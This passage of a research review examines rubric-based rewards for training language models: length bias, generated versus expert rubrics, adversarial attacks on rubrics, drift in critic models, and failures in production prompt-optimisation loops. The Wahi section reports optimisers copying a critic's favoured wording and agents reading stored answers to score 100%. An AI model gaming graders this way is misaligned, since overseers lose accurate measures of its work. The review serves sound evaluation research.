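The evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues is correlational, as they acknowledge. They compared answers to the same prompt from eight stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The number of absence criteria met was not correlated with length. But many things change together during training, so these correlations can't show that the rubric's balance caused the extra length or the errors. A direct test would be to train the same model on rubrics that differ only in that balance.

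Comparing answers to the same prompt was necessary because hard prompts lower rubric scores and increase errors. Pooling all the prompts would have hidden the link between presence criteria and false claims.

The trained model also answered conversations from HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. Judges scoring without rubrics rated it only 0.24 points below the original model overall. This small gap is more likely due to answer length than to HealthBench's rubrics. Training made answers 1.7 times as long on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the other medical prompts. The paper describes the smaller effects on HealthBench as consistent with its more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain this rating, since the model had not trained on them and the judges did not see them.

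Two training experiments come closer to testing the cause. One of them, *ConRub-Med* (2026), compared ordinary met-or-not-met scoring with a version that deducts credit for incorrect content. The penalty raised the average result on medical tests from 49.3 to 51.5, and the full method, which includes the penalty, produced the shortest answers of any variant. These results support the explanation, although the penalty applied to errors in content the rubric already asked for and added no new absence criteria.

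Gunjal and colleagues found no such benefit. Their rubrics included "pitfall" criteria for mistakes to avoid, and removing these left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that the language model writing the rubrics could not predict the mistakes that mattered. HealthBench may also have been insensitive to the change, because its own rubrics give most of their weight to presence criteria.

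### Whether rubric-free judges are a better standard

The verdict against the trained model depends on the judges' own preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the judges instructions that amounted to a short general rubric. The judges had to rate conciseness separately, mark down relevance for padding, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A model that had learned to write long answers was likely to do badly under these instructions.

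The scale for factual correctness also disadvantages long answers. It gives 7 for no errors, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four and 1 for five or more. If a tenth of the claims in each of two answers are false, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and earns a 5, while one with 40 has four and earns a 3. This effect of length may explain part of the fall in the ratings, because the number of presence criteria an answer met had almost no correlation with its share of false claims (−0.01). Counting errors is still reasonable in medicine, where one piece of false advice can do harm even if the rest is correct.

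Other judges have ranked longer medical answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in the judges' rankings on one set of medical questions, after controlling for which model wrote the answer. The longer answers may have deserved their higher rankings if they contained more useful advice. Still, the contrast suggests that how length affects a judge's assessment depends on the judge's instructions and on what the extra text contains.

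A rubric can also favour longer answers even when the critic has no bias towards length. The six judges in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, because those answers usually covered more criteria, not because the judges rewarded length itself. A model in training can therefore raise its score by writing more, as long as the additions meet criteria.

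Human preferences don't easily show which output is better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people preferred the output designed to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, but that output was also longer in nearly every pair. The researchers then reversed which output was longer and asked people to judge again, but concluded that this still could not separate a bias towards length from differences in quality, because rewriting a text to a new length also changes its content.

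The judgments made without the rubric are strong evidence that the rubric missed something, but weaker evidence of how much worse the trained model became. All three judges agreed that it became worse, and long answers with more false claims are a problem for patients. But no doctors compared the two models' answers. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts comparing research plans preferred the rubric-trained model, though the study's length penalty may have prevented the worst bloat.

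### Rubrics written by experts and by models

Language models write many training rubrics because experts are too expensive to write thousands of them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by using these rubrics instead of human-written ones. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. Human annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged two independent versions. Language models then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

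| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

GPT-4o-mini with a human rubric did much better than Gemini 3 Pro with a rubric it wrote itself, so in this test the quality of the rubric mattered more than the strength of the judge. Extra computing power did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% with either 4 or 32 generated rubrics, but reached 75% with two randomly chosen human criteria per task.

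The generated rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. Most of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, since a sensible criterion may be missing from a short human list. The missing human criteria are the more serious problem. One user asked what 120,000 would grow to over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point this out and request the rate. The generated rubric checked the calculation, so it passed an answer that assumed 3% and failed one that requested the rate.

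These figures probably exaggerate the gap on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is also why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared different models as rubric writers in their medical training runs, where rubrics generated from reference answers matched physicians' rubrics. Without reference answers, the choice of writer made little difference. Training led to a score of 34.2% with rubrics from GPT-4o and 31.9% with rubrics from the much smaller Qwen-7B. Expert knowledge therefore seems to matter, but experts may be able to supply it as a good answer instead of a list of criteria.

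Examples and revision also improve generated rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics lacked the clinical detail of human ones, and that showing the model human rubrics for similar questions brought them closer. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) generate several rubrics, keep the one that best separates a set of sample answers, then add missing criteria and remove shallow ones. The resulting scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% better than scores from the best alternative method. This agreement is useful if the expert rubrics are sound, but it can't reveal a fault that the experts also left out.

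### Attacking a generated rubric

A more direct test is to look for a bad answer that scores well. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *ImpossibleRubrics* with 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind requested. Each task pairs a small set of documents with a question they can't settle. A "certificate", hidden from the model that writes the rubric, lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims would be false or unsupported.

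One task required a single exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. Claude Sonnet's rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero and gave full credit for "0.0%" on that point. An answer that gave 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that said the documents gave no basis for a number scored 36.

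In the main test, eleven models wrote rubrics from the question and documents alone. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible, whether or not it was honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded this answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 then checked the attacking answer against the certificate. The rubric failed if the attacking answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one. The table shows failure rates on 150 tasks and on 45 especially hard ones.

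| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| One general rubric that rewards decisive answers | not tested | 64% |
| The certificate itself, turned into a rubric | not tested | 0% |

Seven of the eleven models did no better on the hard tasks than the general rubric, which explicitly penalised hedging. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can act as instructions for an attacker. If a rubric requires a specific figure, for example, the attacker knows to supply one.

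The rates on the hard tasks are inflated because the researchers chose tasks on which at least two of three earlier models had failed. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote new rubrics for the same tasks, its average fell from 96% to 82%. The 0% for the certificate is also partly a result of the study's design, since the researchers took the rubric from the same certificate they used to decide which answers were violations.

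How often a rubric fails also depends on which model checks the answers. The researchers changed only the model that applied the certificate, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacking answers and scores. The failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier check, one of the benchmark's creators had agreed with Opus on 38 of 40 answers, but that was a small sample judged by one person. The results show convincingly that such failures occur, but not how common they are.

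A general warning in the instructions, asking for a rubric that rewards faithful use of the evidence, reduced failures but did not eliminate them. On the hard tasks, the failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was large enough that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it, and even that is uncertain after allowing for three comparisons.

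The researchers also tried 18 of the hard tasks without an attacker. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each task without seeing the rubric, and the researchers selected the one with the highest rubric score. In the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the selected answer was never dishonest. The other five tasks had no honest answers. Choosing from five ordinary answers therefore puts far less pressure on a rubric than a deliberate attack does. Training lies somewhere between the two, since it involves no deliberate deception but samples many thousands of answers and reinforces those that score well.

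### Repairing a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to improve the rubric. In one example, a generated rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a check that catches the error.

Their system, RubricArmor, repeats this process automatically. An attacker writes a complete answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes its main defect. If the critic gives the answer full marks, a separate judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious. If so, a repair model rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the critic now marks the answer down and a reviewer finds that the change is justified and doesn't exclude valid answers. The process stops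 after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini was the critic and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was used for every other role. Rubrics written in one step scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 74.0% for rubrics from the best competing method, *Chasing the Tail*, and 77.1% for RubricArmor's.

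The attacker had to write an answer that met the rubric and also give it a deliberate defect. Accuracy was only 71.7% when it described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when its answer met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. The repairs mostly made existing criteria more precise, so the improvement did not come from longer rubrics. On one of the benchmarks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

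The better rubrics also helped in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests and compared five ways of writing the rubrics. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B, *Chasing the Tail* had a slightly higher win rate on AlpacaEval than RubricArmor (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9% after a correction for answer length. This suggests that less of RubricArmor's gain came from longer answers.

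GPT-4.1 judged all these tests and GPT-4.1-mini was the critic in training, so some of the gain could come from weaknesses the two models share. No human raters compared the trained models' answers. The quality of the repaired rubrics also depends on how well the attacker finds gaps. For more than half of the requests, the process ended because three rounds in a row produced no accepted change, which may mean that the rubric was sound or that the attacker could not find the remaining gaps. A model in training makes many more attempts and could still find a gap that the attacker missed.

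## Evidence of drift in the critic, the rubric and its authors

RubricArmor repairs a rubric before training and does not change it afterwards. In a loop that runs for months, scores can still drift because the critic, the rubric authors' standards or the revised model's answers change.

### The same texts graded by successive versions

The simplest way to measure a change in the critic is to have two versions grade the same texts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam marked from 0 to 1,000. Twelve models, including five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same provider, graded every essay three times.

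| Change of critic | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to be chance, and they went in both directions. In the largest, Sonnet's average fell by 133 points while its correlation with the human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. Correlation is a common measure of agreement, but it does not detect a shift that affects all essays alike.

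More recently, Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using its official form. A rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 counted as acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, released seven months apart. On 60 papers, it fell by 53 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. OpenAI's models changed much less, and on a smaller sample none of them accepted more than 29% of the papers.

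Editing the prompt also changed acceptance rates, by up to 25 percentage points. Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the smaller sample with the standard set-up and 57% when Guo replaced the long system prompt with a single line. The same edit changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. To set the standard explicitly, Guo also told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%. A developer therefore can't assume that an instruction that calibrated one version will calibrate the next.

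To find the source of the shift, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews and asked models to rate the remaining criticism. The share of acceptances was 35 points lower for Opus 5.5's criticism than for Opus 4.6's, even when an OpenAI model did the rating. The newer version listed more than twice as many weaknesses per paper, and the OpenAI model found that the paper's text supported 83% of them, close to the 87% for the older version. The newer critic may simply be more thorough. In a loop that passes comments to the revised model, updating the critic in this way would change the advice as well as the score.

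These studies compare versions side by side. Neither followed one service for months, and Guo generated all the reviews within eight days. There is less evidence that critics change without any announcement. To detect such changes, Sunkavalli sent the same twelve essays to each model at three points during data collection, but found only that Sonnet 4 had been withdrawn partway through the study. Withdrawal is also a practical problem, because a developer can't use a withdrawn critic to grade anything again.

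### Separating the critic's shift from real progress

An anchor set is a fixed collection of answers that the developer regrades with each new version of the critic. Because the answers stay the same, progress in the revised model can't affect their grades, so any consistent change must come from the critic or its instructions.

Suppose a loop revises a customer service prompt. Replies produced with the prompt averaged 6.0 out of 10 in March and 7.0 in June, but the provider updated the critic in between. Both versions of the critic have graded the same 100 replies, which the developer stored.

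| | March, old critic | June, new critic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies from the current prompt | 6.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| The 100 stored replies | 5.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |

progress = change in current score − change in anchor score = 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5

Half of the one-point rise comes from re-scaling. If the loop's target was 8.0 in March, the developer must raise it to 8.5 to keep the same standard, or the loop will stop too early.

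More anchors make the correction more precise. If the difference between the two critics' grades varies from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 anchors put the critic's shift between about 0.3 and 0.7 points. With 25 anchors the range is 0.1 to 0.9, so the progress could be almost nothing or nearly a full point.

Sunkavalli tested a similar correction on the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Without it, a class whose writing had not changed would appear to have dropped 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores reduced this false drop to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of trials. Grading 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100.

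The subtraction requires the old critic's grades, but not human grades. Human grades show whether the new version is closer to people's judgement. In Guo's smaller sample, human reviewers gave an accepting rating in 31% of their reviews, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for Opus 5.5.

### When subtracting the average is not enough

A new critic can also rank answers differently or stop telling them apart. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found examples of both when three pairs of open models graded research proposals. The table gives the average shift in scores, measured in standard deviations. Turnover is the share of the top 30% of proposals that the new version replaced with others. Some turnover occurs even when the same version grades twice, so the last column gives the turnover beyond that amount.

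| Change of critic | Average shift | Turnover in the top 30% | Excess turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average shift was small because the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Mistral's new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each and listed their defects. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same version graded computer code without this problem, so a developer has to test a new critic on the loop's own task.

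Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each problem. If only the average has moved, the developer can adjust the scores. If the order has changed, the developer must either regrade the old answers with the new critic or keep the old critic. If the new critic no longer distinguishes answers, the developer should not use it. They estimate that about 200 gradings of anchors are enough to tell these cases apart. A uniform shift does not affect GRPO, but the other two problems can.

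A change like Gemma's can also make the calculation in the customer-service example wrong. Suppose the new critic scores good replies one point higher than before and poor replies the same. If half of the anchors are good, their average rises by 0.5. If all the current replies are good, their average rises by one point because of the critic alone, and subtracting the anchors' rise leaves 0.5 points of false progress. Anchors should therefore cover the quality range of the current replies. The developer can also have the new critic grade the replies saved from March, which avoids estimating its shift from a different set.

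Even a well-chosen anchor set can't show that the critic is right about the latest answers, because the critic may make more errors on optimised text.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If a developer tests for a change at the usual 5% level, twenty independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a common version of this practice, with a new test after every anchor grade, and got false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

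Li's alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and, before each anchor grade, bets that the gap between the critic's grades and the human grades has changed from its usual size. If the critic has not changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. A similar process monitors the quality of new answers. If the anchor process triggers an alarm before the second process does, or soon after, the system attributes the problem to the critic.

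This rule correctly identified a change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. It also attributed the effect of a stricter grading prompt to the critic in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. The anchors give a timely alarm only if the developer grades them often enough. When the critic and product change together, the rule attributes the change to the critic, which can hide a real decline in quality.

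### Standards that change as people read

A rubric's authors can change what they want after reading the outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). Nine people who use language models in their work tried the team's tool, EvalGen. GPT-4 suggests criteria for a prompt, the user edits them and marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen picks the automatic checks that best match those marks.

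The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading helped them discover their criteria. Those who started by grading still refined their criteria as they graded more, and even went back to change earlier grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them in advance.

A rubric author grading answers about a minor burn might add a rule against ice only after reading an answer that recommends it. Suppose the author grades 100 answers and adds the rule after the first 50. Before the change, 80% of answers pass. A fifth of those would fail under the new rule, so the pass rate drops to 64% although the answers are no worse. A critic that applies the final rubric perfectly will disagree with about eight of the first 50 grades, and the developer may blame the critic for them. Regrading the first 50 under the final rubric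 removes this error.

The study was qualitative and did not measure the size of the effect. Some of the changed grades may have been ordinary inconsistency, like that of the AstraZeneca researchers who graded some questions twice. A study of nine people working on one task also can't show whether standards settle after fifty outputs or keep moving for months. One careful round of grading before the loop starts may be enough if they settle, but if they keep moving, the human grades on an anchor set will go out of date too. The anchors would still reveal a change in the critic, but not whether it had moved closer to what people now want.

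### When the revised model outgrows its rubric

A rubric loses its influence on training as the revised model learns to meet the criteria. If a share p of the answers to a prompt meets a criterion, the variance of the verdicts on that criterion is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half the answers meet it, 0.11 when seven of eight do, and 0 when all do, at which point the criterion no longer influences a GRPO update.

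The remaining differences then matter more than they should. Suppose four answers score 0.95 and four score 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it pushes the two groups apart as strongly as if they had scored 0.2 and 0.8. If the 0.05 gap comes from a critic's mistake on one minor criterion, that mistake determines the whole update.

Several methods therefore add new criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineRubrics, which starts from human-written criteria. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to a prompt, with one answer in each pair from the model being trained and the other from an earlier version of it. Differences that the rubric doesn't cover become new criteria, about eight per prompt after duplicates are removed. One of these criteria rewarded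 answers that avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which the original rubrics might have encouraged.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports. GPT-4.1 writes the first criteria for each question from web search results, and these stay in use throughout training. As training proceeds, GPT-4.1 reads the model's latest reports and adds criteria for new strengths and faults, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. The system then drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which their scores differ most.

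*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) also trains the model that writes the rubric. The rubric writer reads eight answers from the revised model and earns a reward for criteria that split them, measured by p(1 − p). Reversing every verdict would earn the same reward while ranking the worst answers first, so the rubric writer earns a second reward if its criteria also correctly order a separate set of already ranked answers, which it doesn't see when writing the criteria.

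*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, which alternates between training a rubric writer and training a critic so that together they pick the answer people preferred. Both learn from a fixed set of comparisons and then stay unchanged while they are used to train the revised model. This makes the critic better at the start, but it does not adapt as the revised model changes.

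### How much updating helps

The table compares each method with its closest rival. Results can't be compared across methods because the models and judges differ.

| Method | Rival | Measure | Rival's result | Method's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Human rubrics, never updated | Score on unchanged human rubrics | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| OnlineRubrics | Human rubrics, never updated | AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4 | 55.0 |
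| OnlineRubrics | Human rubrics, never updated | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| DynamicRubric | Rubrics from a 235B model, never updated | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric writer and critic trained separately | Average of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval | 51.3 | 53.4 |

In *DR Tulu*, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points. The gap widened during training, as would be expected if fixed rubrics become less useful over time.

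OnlineRubrics' largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after the correction for length. Not all of the benefit comes from following the model as it changes, either. Rezaei and colleagues tried adding criteria based on single answers from the starting model, which don't reflect anything the model learns later. This version scored 62.9 on the unchanged human rubrics, close to the full method's 63.2. It reached only 48.1 on AlpacaEval, so the comparisons with the current model seem to have mattered there.

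DynamicRubric's lead over fixed rubrics has several possible causes, because its rubric writer also had special training and could read the answers. To isolate the effect of updating, the researchers trained the model for one round, then continued with either the old rubric writer or one retrained on the revised model's new answers. The retrained writer produced larger gains on all four tests of open-ended writing and conversation. This is the most direct evidence that a rubric writer becomes less useful as the model changes, though it covers only one further round. Rubric-ARM kept improving a model on average over three rounds without any update, so a good fixed critic can stay useful for a while.

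### The price of a moving standard

If the rubric is fixed, the revised model can try to exploit the same gap in it thousands of times. New criteria can close the gap before the exploit becomes common in the model's answers, but they also change what the score means. Suppose a model's answers meet three of four equally weighted criteria and score 0.75. Later they meet all four, so the system replaces the criteria with four harder ones, and the answers meet two of them. The score is now 0.50, lower than at first, although the answers have improved.

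In *DR Tulu*, a higher training reward did not necessarily mean better benchmark results, and the changing criteria may be one reason. Developers need a fixed test to measure progress. Rezaei and colleagues checked their models ten times in each pass through the data against human rubrics, to which they never added the new criteria.

Dropping criteria that no longer separate the answers can remove useful safeguards. If every answer tells the reader when to see a doctor, that criterion has no effect on the next update, but it would penalise any later answer that left the advice out. The system may also drop a criterion that every answer fails, which could be the most important one. Shao and colleagues limit these risks by never deleting the original criteria.

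An updated critic can also drift towards the revised model's habits. Criteria based on differences between answers can't detect a fault that all the answers share, such as a needless opening summary. If only some answers have the summary, a rubric writer may mistake it for a strength and reward it. The ranked answers in DynamicRubric are meant to prevent such mistakes. Without them, the rubric writer's average accuracy on six tests of human and other preferences fell from 58.1% to 56.9%, a small loss that might grow over a longer run.

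Comparing the current model with the starting model should expose habits that have built up slowly, while comparing it with the version from one step earlier shows only the latest change. OnlineRubrics tried both. On AlpacaEval, using the starting model gave a slightly higher score with length correction (31.5 against 30.4) and a slightly lower one without it (54.0 against 55.0), but differences this small could be due to chance. To find out whether an updated rubric has absorbed the model's habits, people would need to grade answers from several stages of training by a fixed standard.

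## Reports from production loops and model developers

Researchers set out to measure most of the problems described so far, but developers who run loops for other purposes also find faults they didn't plan to study, and some publish accounts of them. One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, but even many cases don't show how often it happens, because developers write up what they notice and rarely count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

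### Ten test suites and a list of failures

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the most detailed account, covering several months in which loops automatically rewrote prompts for commercial use. Nine of the ten test suites dealt with contracts and compliance rules. These had between 9 and 100 cases each, and most had fewer than 20. The tenth consisted of 54 software repositories for code review. All the models came from one provider.

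In the compliance suites, human contract reviewers had decided whether each clause broke a rule, marked the words at fault and written down their reason. A program checked the agent's decision and the words it marked, and a critic decided whether the agent's reason meant the same as the reviewer's. In two contract suites, the agent wrote free text and the critic checked it against a written statement of what it should contain.

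The paper counts eleven failures, though its list has twelve entries. It groups them by where the score went wrong.

| Where the score went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The critic's judgement | Overrating tidy code with serious defects; ranking a typo above a real violation; rejecting correct reasons in unfamiliar words; giving the score before the reasons |
| The scoring software | Entering default scores for unreadable output; crashing on correct output in a new format; rejecting correct but shortened quotations |
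| The reference labels | Swapping right and wrong during import; a test case that no honest answer can pass |
| The optimisation | Copying the critic's favoured vocabulary; tuning a critic to a small sample; reading stored answers |

Wahi came across these while working towards other goals, and warns against inferring from the list how common each one is.

### The critic's favourite words

The critic that compared reasons gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The model that rewrote the agent's prompt found this out without any hint and had the agent wrap every explanation in a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying defects.

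These percentages probably come from very few cases. The compliance suites had 9 to 19 cases each, and 3 passes out of 13 would give 23.1%. The 80.0% figure must come from a different number of cases, since no whole number of passes out of 13 gives that result.

The starting figure may also have been too low. In another case, the agent and the human reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The agent said the contractor does not control and deliver revenue, and the reviewer said the document was the wrong type of contract for such a target. The critic failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. If the critic often did this, some of the explanations that passed after the change had been right all along. The 57-point rise would then combine undeserved credit with credit the critic should have given earlier, and none of it would reflect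 a better agent.

### Faults outside the critic

One early prototype loop revised the critic's prompt to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to human ratings. One edit replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The critic then wrote free text without any ratings, which the scoring program could not read, so it entered a 3 for every quality. The average distance from the human ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop promoted the empty rubric as its best version. A person later discovered the mistake.

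A constant score of 3 can have the lowest average error because it is never more than 2 points off. Suppose people rate three programs 1, 3 and 4, and a generous critic rates them 4, 4 and 5. The critic's average error is 1.67 points, although it puts the best program first. Giving every program a 3 has an average error of only 1 point. The empty rubric would have scored badly on a measure of ranking, because identical scores can't rank anything.

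The software also made the opposite mistake. After one edit, the agent returned correct findings, but as a list instead of a single object, which crashed the scoring program. Depending on how the software handled the crash, either the run stopped, or the edit scored 0% and the loop discarded it.

Another program checked whether the agent had quoted the right words from a contract. It divided the number of distinct words shared by the agent's and the reviewer's quotations by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and required a score of at least 0.5. If the reviewer marked 40 distinct words and the agent quoted only the 18 that mattered, the score would be 0.45 and a correct answer would fail.

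A wrong label did more lasting damage. The program that imported the human reviewers' decisions labelled a clause as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing from its record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked compulsory tax clauses but was labelled "compliant". The agent correctly reported the omission, but the critic followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The loop then tried to fix this supposed error by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

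A stronger critic would probably have made the same mistake, since its task was to apply the label. In a suite of 17 cases, one wrong label accounts for about 6 percentage points of the score, so an edit that matches that label can look like real progress.

In some early runs, agents that could read files found stored answers from previous evaluations, which raised their scores to 100%.

### Six rounds of work on a critic

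The code critic scored tidy-looking programs too highly. One service reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the service. The critic praised the naming and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program kept opening connections to events without closing them. The critic gave it 4 and the expert gave it 2. A third contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, but the critic called the error handling defensive and gave the program 4. The critic had picked out the relevant code but misjudged it, so an instruction to read more carefully would not have helped.

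Wahi spent six rounds trying to bring this critic's ratings closer to the reference ratings of the 54 repositories. The table shows the reported percentages converted to numbers of exact matches.

| Round | Change to the critic's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
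| 3 | Maximum score for programs that leak memory | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum score for unclosed event connections | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

The four rounds of rubric edits brought no gain. In the sixth round, exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, although the rubric's wording did not change. Wahi argues that a critic can ignore or dilute an instruction, but it cannot base a score on reasons it has not yet written. If the score comes first, the reasons can only justify it. If the score still came before the step-by-step verification in round 4, this would also explain why the verification did little.

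The numbers are too small to prove this. The critic gained five matches over round 5 but only three over the original prompt, and each version ran only once. Even if five repositories became matches and none stopped matching, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The effects of the rubric edits are uncertain too, because a useful edit might add only two matches, which variation in a single run could easily hide, and a rule about memory leaks can help only with the few programs that have them. Still, the result agrees with the 2023 finding that GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong maths answers when it reasoned before giving a verdict.

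The reference ratings are also less reliable than they appear. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to come within an average of 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings scored the other 39. For most of the suite, the table therefore measures agreement between two models, as the paper acknowledges.

Another of the listed failures is overfitting. After tuning on 15 repositories, the critic's final prompt matched the ratings on 80% of them, compared with 51.9% of all 54. The paper attributes the gap to the prompt suiting those 15 repositories and not others. If they were the 15 that the engineers rated, as seems likely, the critic matched 12 of the 15 human ratings and 16 of the 39 model-written ones (41%). Overfitting could produce this gap, but so could errors in the model's ratings.

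A larger experiment also found that rewriting a critic's instructions often fails. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B rate news summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. The much larger Qwen3-235B rewrote the small model's instructions over twelve rounds, guided by the ratings the small model had got wrong. The study compared the critic's ratings with experts' ratings of 480 summaries, using a rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of ratings agree on order.

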